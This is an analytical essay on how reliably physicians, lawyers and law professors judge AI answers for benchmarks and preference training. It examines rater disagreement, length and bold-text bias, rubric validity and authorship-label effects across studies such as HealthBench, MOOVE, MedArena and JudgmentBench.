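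Neither finding explains much of the disagreement. The uncertainty tags together accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Some of the rest may be inconsistency by individual physicians, but we can't tell how much, because no physician judged the same case twice and 94% of cases had only two raters. In a study of breast biopsies that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists looked at the same slides twice. For atypia, a borderline category between normal tissue and cancer, they repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time. If doctors are that inconsistent on some of the HealthBench cases, better questions and criteria could remove only part of the disagreement.

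### Longer tasks and legal work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is an OpenAI test of professional tasks from 44 occupations, including law and nursing. Experienced members of each occupation compared pieces of work without knowing which came from a person and which from a model. They took over an hour per comparison on average, whereas a doctor who labels chatbot answers may have only minutes for each.

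The researchers recorded each verdict as 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if the expert preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. They measured agreement as the average of

1 − |H₁ − H₂|

where H₁ and H₂ are two experts' verdicts on the same work. A tie against a win therefore earns half credit. Experts scored 71% on this measure, and OpenAI's automated grader scored 66% against the experts. Two people tossing coins would score 50%, so the experts were less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. The team reported no kappa or alpha because the verdicts are ordered scores, although alpha has versions for ordered scores.

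Agreement was highest for the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. Expert labels may therefore become less reliable as models improve and the remaining differences get finer. The automated grader also agreed less with experts when it judged the stronger OpenAI models, so the gap may be larger than the five-point average where developers most want to use the grader.

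*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tested agreement on legal compliance, using 120 extracts of technical documentation that a language model wrote for fictional AI systems. Six people with legal training, three per extract, rated how likely each system was to comply with a particular article of the European Union's AI Act, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). Agreement (alpha) was 0.651, which the researchers call moderate and too low for strong conclusions. On one extract about credit scoring, the ratings were 1, 5 and 5.

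Here, unlike in HealthBench, individual raters made a large difference. One was consistently harsh, by 0.917 points on average, and another was lenient by 0.600 points. Without those two, alpha would have been 0.786. Marino and colleagues kept them in because dropping raters after seeing the results would have made agreement look better than it was. A harsh rater and a lenient one partly cancel out if both rate every item, but with only three raters per extract, the result can depend on which raters a developer assigned.

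Exam markers also differ widely, even when they have a model solution. In a German study from Nagl's survey, 15 or 16 markers graded each of 15 practice scripts on a scale that runs to 18 points. The markers had no scheme for allocating points, and the highest and lowest grades for the same script were 6.47 points apart on average. In another German study, grades were 5.25 points apart without such a scheme and 2.94 points apart with one.

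In *BenGER* (2026), a set of German legal cases for testing AI, three reviewers graded each of 45 solutions. The intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.63 for one reviewer and 0.84 for the average of three, close to what the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. Reviewers were less consistent on solutions that people wrote with AI help, where the ICC for one reviewer was 0.46, compared with 0.71 for unaided human work and 0.69 for work by AI alone. This comparison is tentative because each group had only 15 solutions.

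### Is disagreement an error?

Researchers disagree about how to treat such splits. Under the traditional approach, each item has a correct label and disagreement is error, so developers should write clearer instructions, train their raters and take the majority verdict. Computer scientists such as Barbara Plank and Valerio Basile argue that qualified people can have good reasons to judge the same item differently. On their view, a majority vote discards information, and developers should keep all the labels.

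In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three qualified examiners graded the same 15 Thai bar exam essays using the official rules and a model answer. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.36 overall, but it was 0.75 for the ten essays on two of the questions and −0.34 for the five essays on the third.

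The disagreement came from three of those five essays. The candidates had reached the right conclusion about a company director's authority but had not cited the section of the code that decides the point. The grading rules give 0 or 1 out of 10 to a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning, and 7 or 8 to one with good reasoning. They don't specify which applies when the decisive section is missing. All three examiners noticed the omission, but one gave the essays 1, 1 and 2, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8.

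Neither reading is clearly a mistake. The first essay's average score is 5.3, which none of the examiners would defend. German law gives candidates some protection in such cases. According to Nagl, examiners may not mark a defensible and consistently argued solution as wrong.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues also had 26 language models grade the essays. On the three disputed essays, 22 scored in or near the range of the two lenient examiners, and none reproduced the strict reading. Three leading models agreed with each other far more than the examiners did, with an alpha of 0.77 across all 15 essays, but their agreement excluded a reading that a qualified examiner held. A developer who chooses the AI grader that best matches the examiners' average will tend to choose one that leaves out the minority reading.

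The right response to a disagreement depends on its cause. Training might have helped the harsh and lenient raters of the AI Act documents. The physicians who lacked facts about a patient needed a question that included those facts, and the Thai examiners needed someone to decide the rule. Pooling votes hides these causes, but raters' written reasons or a second look at the disputed items can reveal them.

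### Labels without a settled preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some raters have no judgement to report, although both sides of this dispute assume that they do. They build on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. This suggests that many of them had no stable opinion. Jon Krosnick argued in 1991 that such people may answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Psychologists have since shown that people often form a preference only when asked for one, and that wording can change the result. For example, people respond differently to a 90% survival rate than to a 10% death rate.

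Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in two public datasets of ratings by ordinary annotators. One annotator saw the same exchange three times, in which a chatbot replied to "Hello" with a greeting, and rated it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The researchers examined 44 cases in which an annotator had given identical answers scores at least 15 points apart. They judged that 25 involved no real preference, 14 involved a preference made up on the spot, four involved confusion about the task, and one reflected a genuine but unsettled view. These proportions apply only to inconsistent ratings.

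The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful requests to an AI would be. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a paraphrase of it.

Such inconsistency may bias the result, in this case towards leniency, rather than only add noise that tends to average out. The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests.

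Part of this may have another explanation. Someone who rates nearly every request close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so consistency and severity would go together even if the severe raters were no more thoughtful. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that filtering annotators produces a better reward model. They also consider inattention as an explanation for the results, but note that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks.

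Doctors and lawyers can lack a view on a particular case, especially outside their specialty, even though their views about their own field are far more settled than the public's views about a chatbot's greeting. In *Think Like a Doctor*, a gastroenterologist marked the two options as "comparable" in 22 of 41 scenarios, mostly ones that did not involve the digestive system. Philipp's physicians could decline to judge an answer if they lacked the expertise. The median physician declined for 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine language models that did the same task declined at most 0.51% of the time.

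A form that offers only A or B would force everyone who abstained to choose one. Premise 2 is therefore most plausible when the question supplies the relevant facts, the standard is explicit, the case falls within the rater's specialty, and the rater is free to decline. Developers can check whether judgements are settled by showing raters a few of the same pairs again some weeks later, and by changing the order or wording.

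### What averaging can and cannot remove

Developers who find that experts disagree often respond by collecting more votes. Suppose doctors estimate how much safer answer A is than answer B. Each doctor's estimate has an independent error with a typical size of 1, and all the doctors also lean 0.5 towards the longer answer. The typical error of the average of n doctors, measured as the root mean square, is

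√(0.5² + 1²/n)

| Number of doctors | Typical error of their average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 0.71 |
| 25 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.51 |

Going from one doctor to four cuts the error by 0.41, which is well worth paying for. The next 21 doctors cut it by only another 0.17, and no number of doctors can bring it below 0.5. Nobody can detect the remaining error from the votes alone, because a lean that every doctor shares looks just like a real difference in safety. Repeating the exercise with new doctors would not expose it either, because the averages of two separate panels of 25 would typically differ by about 0.28, while both leaned 0.5 towards the longer answer.

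## What clinicians reward when they choose

Premise 3 is that an expert's choice reflects the judgement the developer wants, such as which answer is safer, rather than a preference for length, tone or layout. Votes alone cannot test this, because a doctor who picks A for its safety and a doctor who picks A for its neat headings cast the same vote. Researchers therefore need a second measurement of the same two answers.

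In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) got that second measurement from the clinicians themselves. Their data come from MOOVE (Massive Open Online Validation and Evaluation), a platform where clinicians compare AI answers to medical questions. More than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries made 26,804 choices between answers by 13 language models, without knowing which model wrote which answer. They also scored answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy. A score of −1 means the answer has a notable problem that could mislead, and −2 means it is dangerous or seriously misleading. The researchers count both as failures.

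The models in this study and the others below date from 2025 or earlier, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current systems. The studies are still useful evidence about the people who rated the models.

### How often choices and scores disagree

In 5,168 comparisons, the clinician who chose between the two answers also scored both on every criterion. The researchers used these scores to calculate two rates for each criterion. The contradiction rate is the share of comparisons in which the chosen answer scored lower than the rejected one. It was 4.0% for harmlessness and 2.1% for accuracy. The non-informativeness rate is the share in which the chosen answer scored no higher, so it includes both contradictions and ties, which the table shows separately. It was 46.0% for harmlessness and 39.0% for accuracy.

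| Criterion | Chosen answer scored higher | Same score | Chosen answer scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |

When a clinician gave the two answers different scores for harmlessness, they chose the less harmful one 93% of the time, and when the accuracy scores differed, they chose the more accurate one 97% of the time. These figures reflect better on clinicians' choices than Elhassan and colleagues' conclusion that preference is a poor proxy for safety.

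The ties are harder to interpret. Suppose both answers to the warfarin question warn about bleeding and suggest paracetamol. A doctor would give both +2 for harmlessness and then choose on other grounds, perhaps because one is easier to follow. That choice is reasonable, but it contains no information about safety, and the stored label looks the same as one from a doctor who rejected a dangerous answer. In 19.8% of comparisons, the chosen answer had no advantage on any of the available safety criteria.

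The low contradiction rates may also make clinicians look more consistent than they are. Each clinician supplied both the choice and the scores, and one who has decided that answer A is better may score it higher on every criterion. Answers that failed on accuracy or harmlessness also scored lower on the other criteria. Those answers may have been worse in many ways, or a general impression may have influenced all the scores. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it compares clinicians' choices only with their own scores.

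### What predicts the choice

The researchers also asked which qualities best predicted the choices. They fitted a logistic regression, a formula that turns differences between two answers into a probability that the clinician picks the first. They did this separately for three groups of features and then for all of them together, and measured the fit with McFadden's pseudo-R²:

R² = 1 − (log-likelihood of the fitted model) / (log-likelihood of a model with no features)

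Each pair enters the data twice, once in each order, so the model with no features gives each option a probability of 50%. A pseudo-R² of 0 means that the formula gave the clinician's choice a probability of 50%, and 1 means that it gave 100%. The last column of the table converts the results to these probabilities, using a geometric mean.

| Features | Pseudo-R² | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
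|---|---|---|
| Refusing to answer, or referring the patient elsewhere | 0.0002 | 50% |
| Accuracy and harmlessness scores | 0.551 | 73% |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 | 75% |
| All of these | 0.731 | 83% |

Elhassan and colleagues call length, clarity and completeness "surface" features, and report that these features explain slightly more of clinicians' preferences than safety does. The difference in pseudo-R² is only 0.037, and the surface group has three features to the safety group's two. Most of what the two groups explain overlaps. Adding the surface features to the safety scores raises the pseudo-R² by 0.18, and adding the safety scores to the surface features raises it by 0.14. The remaining 0.41 could be attributed to either group, because clinicians tended to rate the same answers as safe, accurate, clear and complete.

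It is odd to call completeness superficial, because an answer about warfarin that leaves out the signs of bleeding is less safe. The doctor in the *Montgomery* case was at fault for an omission. Clarity can also matter clinically if a patient has to act on the advice. Of the three features, only length is plainly about form, and the study does not report how well length alone predicts choices.

The same laboratory, at the Lausanne university EPFL, treats completeness as a clinical quality in other work. In *Fully Open Meditron*, Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin and colleagues (2026) score answers to MOOVE questions on nine clinical criteria, including "relevance and completeness", harmlessness and logical reasoning.

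The figure for refusals and referrals is also hard to interpret, because few answers declined to respond or sent the patient to a doctor. These behaviours could not have decided many choices, even if clinicians minded them.

When Elhassan and colleagues repeated the analysis within specialties, surface features accounted for 66% of the explained preference in urology, 58% in surgery and 54% in internal medicine. The researchers infer that expertise does not stop clinicians from being swayed by fluent writing. Their data cannot show this, because only clinicians voted and there were no non-experts to compare them with.

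Clinicians' choices still reflect more than their own judgements of safety and accuracy. Adding the answers' length, clarity and completeness to the safety scores noticeably improves predictions of which answer clinicians choose. Premise 3 is therefore false in its strict form, in which a doctor picks A only because it is safer. The weaker claim that clinicians usually choose the safer answer when they notice a difference in safety is better supported.

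### A popular model can still fail often

The study's main comparison is between models. The table shows six of the twelve models with reported results, ordered by Bradley–Terry score.

| Model | Preference score | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 12.3% |
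| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% |

Elhassan and colleagues stress that the most preferred model, GPT-OSS, failed on harmlessness 10.8 percentage points more often than "a more conservative model". That model is Gemini 2.5 Flash, which came second in preference. Clinicians liked the two almost equally. The gap of 0.09 between their preference scores implies that clinicians would choose GPT-OSS over Gemini about 52% of the time, and the margins of error overlap. The votes therefore reflected little of the difference in harmlessness, though GPT-OSS failed more than twice as often, and the comparison does not show clinicians rejecting a cautious model in favour of a reckless one.

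The researchers also report a correlation of −0.61 between preference and harmlessness failures. But the figures they list for the twelve models give a correlation of only about −0.06, so popular models failed about as often as unpopular ones. With so few models, the true value could plausibly lie between −0.6 and 0.5.

The models also did not answer the same questions. Models that can read images had to interpret electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity), and 89.9% of those answers failed on harmlessness or accuracy, compared with 0.5% in endocrinology, which deals with hormones. GPT-4o's high rate of accuracy failures partly reflects the ECGs it was given. Llama's perfect record on accuracy probably rests on very few ratings, since the margin of error for its average score extends past the top of the scale. The researchers acknowledge the uneven mix and say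 the results are not a safety ranking of the models.

Length raises the same difficulty. Winning answers were longer than losing ones. Separately, 49.7% of long answers failed on harmlessness, against 22.6% of short ones. Hard cases may lead to both long answers and more failures, and the researchers did find more failures on longer case descriptions, so these results don't show that clinicians prefer the more dangerous answer because it is longer. Both percentages are higher than the harmlessness failure rate of any model the researchers list, which suggests that they calculated the two sets of figures on different bases.

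Even with these reservations, a high preference score does not guarantee a low failure rate. GPT-OSS ranked first, although almost one in five of its harmlessness ratings was a failure. A hospital choosing a model also needs to know the failure rate, preferably for its own specialties.

### The safety-adjusted ranking

Elhassan and colleagues propose using the clinicians' scores to correct their votes. If a clinician preferred answer B but gave A a higher score for harmlessness or accuracy, the researchers record a win for A. When they refit the Bradley–Terry formula to the corrected labels, several of the more cautious models moved up the ranking, and some persuasive but weaker ones moved down.

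Going by the contradiction rates, the correction would reverse only between 4.0% and 6.1% of the labels in the 5,168 comparisons with full scores. It leaves the label unchanged when the scores tie, although clarity or length is most likely to have decided those votes. The rule also ignores severity, so a drop from +2 to +1 counts as much as a drop from +2 to −2. If B is more accurate but A is less harmful, the rule as described overturns the clinician's vote, whichever difference is larger.

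The adjustment also relies on ratings from the same people who cast the votes. Suppose a doctor prefers answer B for its friendly tone but gives it −2 for harmlessness because it allows ibuprofen with warfarin. The adjustment corrects for that preference. But if the doctor has forgotten that the two drugs interact, both answers get +2 and B still wins. The method usefully makes clinicians' votes consistent with their stated views on safety, but it cannot correct those views.

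Clinicians' evaluations on MOOVE are also used in training. CHUV, the university hospital in Lausanne, describes a project in which 241 clinicians from 22 specialties wrote more than 3,700 cases and gave over 12,500 evaluations. The project used them to adjust and test a 70-billion-parameter medical model.

Researchers have also begun to automate the clinicians' role. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues use a language model to pick the better of two answers, after comparing its choices with those of 204 human raters. The model agreed with the raters less than the median human did, and it was worse than clinicians at distinguishing between answers on harmlessness and fairness, so the researchers advise against relying on it for those qualities when deciding whether a model is ready for use.

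One published verdict concerns blood tests for a 14-year-old with a severe brain injury. The AI judge praised the winning answer's table. It criticised the losing answer for omitting a marker of nerve damage, then listed the same marker among those that answer had correctly identified.

### Style and substance in MedArena

MedArena is a website where clinicians vote on answers to their own questions. Wu and colleagues let voters explain their choices, and 153 of the 1,571 votes came with a reason. About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, about a fifth concerned accuracy, and about a tenth concerned references and up-to-date guidelines.

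These shares are rough. Fewer than one vote in ten included a reason, and clinicians who write one may differ from those who don't. A language model sorted the comments into overlapping categories. For example, one comment filed under depth and detail praised an answer for covering what to do if the patient has psoriasis, which is a clinical point. Some clinicians checked facts closely. One rejected an answer for describing a feature that was not in a microscope image, and another noticed a reference that did not exist.

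Clinicians' reasons also varied with the task. Depth and detail made up 75% of the reasons on questions about clinical documents, while presentation and clarity made up 60% on questions about communicating with patients. When a doctor wants help explaining migraine to a patient, clarity is part of the objective, so it makes sense to reward it.

To test whether style distorted the ranking, Wu and colleagues added style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

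log-odds that A wins = r(A) − r(B) + w₁ × (difference in length) + w₂ × (difference in bold text) + …

with similar terms for lists, headings and citations. The scores r then estimate how the models would compare if their answers looked alike. Scores with and without the style terms had a correlation of 0.96, and the researchers conclude that style did not significantly affect the ranking.

In individual votes, however, bold text had a weight of 0.631 for each standard deviation of difference. Between two equally good models, an advantage of one standard deviation would raise the chance of winning from 50% to 65%. Lists had a negative weight. Winning answers had a median length of 4,386 characters and losing ones 3,804, but length was no longer a significant predictor once the formula included the other terms. Longer answers may have won partly because they came from better-liked models or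 used more bold text.

The gaps between scores can also change even when the correlation is 0.96. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking led Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was near the bottom, by 257 points before the adjustment and by 161 after it. Gemini's expected win rate against Claude falls from 81% to 72%, although each score has a margin of error of around 50 points. It is also unclear which model ranks first after the adjustment. The article's text puts Gemini 2.5 Pro first, but its table omits that model and puts GPT-4o first.

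A small change in order may not matter for a leaderboard. Training is more vulnerable, because a reward model learns from individual pairs of answers and can pick up the preference for bold text even if that preference barely affects the ranking of models. A formula that discounts length to control for style will also discount some quality if better answers are longer because they cover more. Wu and colleagues did not collect separate ratings of accuracy, so they cannot tell whether the detail that clinicians rewarded was correct. They acknowledge that a persuasive but wrong answer could win too often.

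Clinicians may have relied on presentation partly because they spent little time on each comparison. They spent an average of 2.5 minutes on a pair of answers, but the median was 55 seconds. Two answers of typical length total roughly 1,300 words, which would take more than five minutes to read at an ordinary pace. Some clinicians may have started reading while the text was still appearing on screen, and experts can skip familiar material. Still, many probably skimmed the answers before voting, and bold text makes skimming easier.

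### What expertise changes

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024; published in *NEJM AI* in 2025) tested non-experts, who offer a comparison with clinicians. The researchers took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public, and had GPT-3, an early language model, answer them too. Four physicians graded the accuracy of each AI answer as "yes", "maybe" or "no". The researchers then drew up three sets of 30 answers: doctors' answers, high-accuracy AI answers and low-accuracy AI answers. In one experiment, 96 members of the public each rated ten answers without knowing who wrote them.

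| | Doctors' answers | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share rated valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Completeness and satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

People rated the accurate AI answers slightly higher than the inaccurate ones, but the differences in ratings for validity, trustworthiness and completeness were not statistically significant. They rated even the inaccurate AI answers at least as highly as the doctors' answers. They also found both sets of AI answers easier to understand than the doctors' answers, although the three sets did not differ significantly in length or standard readability score.

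The small differences do not prove that the public cannot detect errors, because an experiment with 30 answers in each set could have missed a modest ability to do so. "Low accuracy" also covered answers that most of the physicians had marked "maybe", meaning the information was debatable or depended on the situation. Some of these answers may have contained no definite mistake.

The four physicians who set the accuracy levels knew they were grading AI answers. When three of them also graded the doctors' answers, again knowing the source, they gave the AI significantly lower marks than the doctors for accuracy and completeness. Six other physicians graded the same material without knowing the source, and their marks for the two kinds of answer did not differ significantly. This suggests that the first graders marked some answers as inaccurate partly because they knew a machine had written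 them, though the difference between the two rounds may also be partly due to the change of graders. MOOVE and MedArena avoid this problem by hiding the names of the models.

The MOOVE clinicians seem to have been far more sensitive to accuracy than the public was, but the two results are not directly comparable. Elhassan and colleagues compared clinicians' choices with their own scores, while Shekar and colleagues compared the public's ratings with physicians' grades. Neither team gave the same pairs of answers to both groups. Most likely, training helps clinicians notice errors, but they still like full, clear answers, as ordinary readers do. That preference would have the most influence when two answers seem equally safe, which should happen more often as models make fewer obvious mistakes.

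## What lawyers reward when they choose

The MOOVE clinicians supplied both the choices and the scores that researchers used to check those choices. Studies of lawyers have tested premise 3 with information that the raters did not supply. In one study, researchers fixed each document's quality in advance and later reversed which document was longer. In another, researchers labeled documents with false authors.

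### Comparing choices with rubrics

For *JudgmentBench*, Yang and colleagues had the same lawyers choose between documents and score them with rubrics. They recruited 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience, 11 from two large American firms and 40 through the data company Snorkel AI. The 30 tasks came from Harvey, which makes AI for law firms, and included analysing a court order, drafting questions for potential jurors and revising a contract clause in the client's favour.

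The researchers had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write documents for each task at three levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate". The levels differed in six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and nuance. The researchers deliberately kept the differences subtle. As a check, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 compared excellent documents with good ones and preferred the excellent one 69% of the time.

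For each task, a lawyer received one document at each level and either scored all three with Harvey's rubric or compared them in three pairs. The lawyers alternated between the two methods from task to task and produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 choices.

| | Choosing between two documents | Scoring with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Single judgements that matched the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
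| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Tasks where pooled judgements put "excellent" above "intermediate" | 29 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

Guessing would match the intended order 50% of the time. The table gives the rank correlation averaged over the 30 tasks. The correlation for a task is 1 if the lawyers' pooled judgements put the three levels in the intended order and −1 if they reverse it.

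The choices look far better after pooling because about 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels. If each lawyer has a 66.9% chance of picking the better document and they vote independently, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. A correlation of 0.908 therefore doesn't mean a single lawyer can reliably tell an excellent document from a good one. The correlation could also reflect a shared preference for longer documents.

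### Reversing which document is longer

The original data could hardly separate length from quality. The document at the higher level was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons, and excellent documents were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones. Yang and colleagues therefore asked 12 of the lawyers to judge pairs again with the lengths reversed, and collected 300 judgements. They kept the excellent document and had Claude write a new version of the weaker one, at the same quality setting, with a target length of

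2 × (words in the excellent document) − (words in the original weaker document)

For example, if the excellent document had 2,000 words and the weaker one had 1,000, the new version would have about 3,000. The lawyers picked the excellent document in 70.3% of these comparisons before the reversal and 43.7% after it.

To estimate how much of the original preference was associated with length, the researchers used a simple model:

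before = 50% + Q + L

after = 50% + Q − L

L is the advantage an excellent document gets from being longer, and Q is its advantage from everything else. Solving the two equations gives an L of 13.3 percentage points and a Q of 7.0. The excellent documents originally won 20.3 percentage points more often than chance, so length accounts for 13.3/20.3, or about 66%, of their advantage.

The model assumes that being shorter hurts the excellent document exactly as much as being longer had helped it, and that nothing else changes when Claude rewrites the weaker document. Either assumption could be wrong. In the example, the excellent document starts out twice as long as the weaker one, but the rewritten version of the weaker one is only one and a half times as long as the excellent document. If lawyers respond to proportions, being shorter hurt the excellent document less than being longer had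 helped it, and 66% is too low. If Claude used the extra words for useful analysis, the quality gap shrank, and 66% is too high as an estimate of the effect of length alone. The figure is also imprecise because it is based on only 12 lawyers, with a 95% confidence interval from about 44% to 94%.

The fall of 26.7 points is large even at the low end of its confidence interval, 11.3 points. Pooling the lawyers' choices would not have produced the intended order either. If 17 lawyers each had a 43.7% chance of picking the excellent document, the majority would pick it only about 30% of the time.

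Which document was longer seems to have mattered much more than how much longer it was. In the original comparisons, lawyers chose the higher-level document 64.0% of the time when the gap was at most 337 words, and 65.7% of the time when it was at least 962. Some lawyers may simply have picked the document that looked more thorough. The median comparison took under two minutes, whereas the experts in GDPval took more than an hour on average, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the lawyers may have been quick partly because they relied on shortcuts such as length.

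### Is length a bias or part of legal quality?

Legal work is often better because it covers unusual cases, handles ambiguity and attends to detail, all of which add length. For example, a merger memo that omits the employees' share options is shorter but worse. Completeness was also one of the six qualities that Claude had to vary, so a lawyer who preferred the longer document may have been rewarding what the researchers intended.

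But longer documents also leave more room for mistakes and take clients longer to read. Harvey's rubrics deduct points for invented facts, irrelevant material and other faults. When GPT-5.4 applied them, excellent documents earned more points than intermediate ones on average (10.3 against 9.4) but also lost more (3.0 against 1.9). Excellent documents therefore had a net score of 7.3 and intermediate ones 7.5, so by this measure the additional material lost about as many points as it gained. Lawyers' rubric scores don't show the same clear trade-off, since removing the deductions barely changed how well the scores matched the intended order.

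More experienced lawyers were less likely to choose the documents that Claude wrote to be excellent. Lawyers with up to seven years in practice chose the higher-level document about 74% of the time, compared with 56% for those with 20 years or more. Senior lawyers may care less about length, or they may disagree with Claude about what makes legal work excellent. Both explanations remain open because the most senior group had only seven lawyers and the researchers did not report the length reversal by experience.

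The reversal does not show whether length biased the lawyers' choices, because the new documents differed from the old ones in content as well as length. To test this, researchers would need pairs of documents that make the same legal points at different lengths. Until then, it is safest to treat a lawyer's vote for a longer document as weak evidence of better legal analysis.

### Were rubrics weak, or only these rubrics?

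Harvey's lawyers wrote the rubrics before this experiment, and nobody adapted them to the differences that Claude was told to create. Each task had between 2 and 26 criteria. When two documents from different levels were compared on a single criterion, they earned the same points about three-quarters of the time. One would expect this if many criteria can be met by including a basic point, because three competent documents will all include it.

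Yang and colleagues examined five of the rubrics and found that 67 of the 84 criteria matched one of the six qualities, most often completeness. Few criteria therefore addressed depth or nuance, although the documents were meant to differ in those qualities too. Adding raters would not have fixed this, because they would all have used the same criteria.

The lawyers agreed moderately well when they scored the same document with a rubric (0.442 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Their choices were less consistent. Two lawyers who compared the same two levels on the same task favoured the same level 55.3% of the time. Independent voters who each pick the better document 66.9% of the time would agree 55.7% of the time. When choosing, the lawyers usually read different versions of the documents, which would reduce agreement, so the consistency of their choices can't be fairly compared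 with that of their rubric scores. Still, the rubric scores were fairly consistent and had little to do with the intended order. If one accepts that order as the standard, the scores were reliable but not valid.

That standard is open to question because the order comes from instructions to a language model, not from evidence that clients were better served. An experienced lawyer did think the differences were realistic. Eight AI graders also matched the order more often by choosing than by scoring. Claude Opus 4.8 matched it 89.0% of the time with choices and 46.5% with rubrics. It may have recognised better legal work, or it may only have recognised how a Claude model writes when told to be excellent.

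Other legal studies have had more success with explicit criteria. Nagl lists a test based on the Greek bar exam in which experts marked the important passages in a model answer. An AI grader that used these passages ranked AI systems much as the experts' scores did, with an accuracy of 0.86. This suggests that Harvey's rubrics are a poor basis for dismissing rubrics in general, although graders who use the same model answer can agree even if it leaves out something that matters.

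The choice of method also depends on what a developer needs to know. Comparisons are quick and sensitive to differences that lawyers find hard to put into words. A rubric can reveal that a memo cites a nonexistent case, which matters even if the memo is the better of the two.

### Professors choose between colleagues and AI

*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), a study of contract law, was designed to limit the effect of length. The researchers recruited 16 American professors who teach from the same casebook. The professors submitted questions of the kind students ask after class, and the researchers selected 40. In one, someone promises $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race to Alcatraz, then tries to withdraw the offer when the swimmers are halfway there.

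Each professor answered ten questions that colleagues had written, taking about three minutes per answer and avoiding research where possible. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the same questions, as did Google's NotebookLM, which had access to the casebook. The professors then made 2,918 choices between answers without knowing who had written them. Each time, they had to pick the answer they would rather give to a student, with no ties allowed, and they could flag any answer as harmful to learning.

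When professors compared an AI's answer with a colleague's, they preferred the AI's 75.33% of the time on average. Every professor preferred the AI's answers overall, though one did so only 56% of the time. The professors flagged 3.53% of the AI's answers as harmful, compared with 12.06% of their colleagues' answers. The rates for individual professors' answers ranged from 1.00% to 39.75%, so at least one professor's answers were flagged less often than the AI's.

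These results compare AI answers with professors' quick answers. The instructions asked professors to imagine a long line of students and an important faculty meeting to get to. The professors might have won more often if they'd had an hour and a library. The harm rates count only the problems that professors noticed and chose to flag. In the researchers' trials, each choice took about 45 seconds once people were used to the task, which leaves little time to check whether a confident account of a case is right.

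Salinas and colleagues told the AI systems to write about 90 words and never more than 155. They took these limits from sample answers the professors had submitted with their questions, not from the answers that later competed with the AI, so the two sides may still have differed in length. Of seven text features, length still best predicted the professors' choices. An answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise similar one would win about 65% of the time, an effect similar to that of bold text on MedArena's clinicians.

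The professors tended to choose against two qualities that teachers are supposed to value. An answer one standard deviation easier to read would win only about 43% of the time, and one with more "pedagogical support" about 41%. The researchers measured pedagogical support by counting questions to the student and phrases that guide the student through the reasoning.

The AI's answers won more often than the seven features of length and style predicted, and Salinas and colleagues infer that professors were responding partly to content. This is plausible, but the features are crude counts that do not measure meaning, so the rest of the AI's advantage could come from fluent phrasing as well as better legal content.

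### The effect of an authorship label

An earlier experiment in Czechia shows that Salinas and colleagues had good reason to hide the authors' identities. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI*, Harasta, Novotná and Savelka (2024) gave 33 lawyers and 42 law students two documents in which a tenant acknowledges a debt for unpaid rent. People had written both documents, which were about 200 and 250 words long and met the requirements of the Czech Civil Code.

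A banner labelled each document "AI-generated" or "human-crafted". Half the participants saw the shorter document labelled as AI and the longer one as human, and the other half saw the labels swapped. Participants rated correctness from 1 to 5.

| | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Longer document | 4.87 | 4.44 |
| Shorter document | 4.50 | 4.00 |

The AI label lowered the longer document's rating by 0.43 points and the shorter one's by 0.50. Across both documents, correctness averaged 4.69 with the human label and 4.21 with the AI label. Lawyers (4.55 against 4.24) seemed less affected than students (4.81 against 4.19), but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

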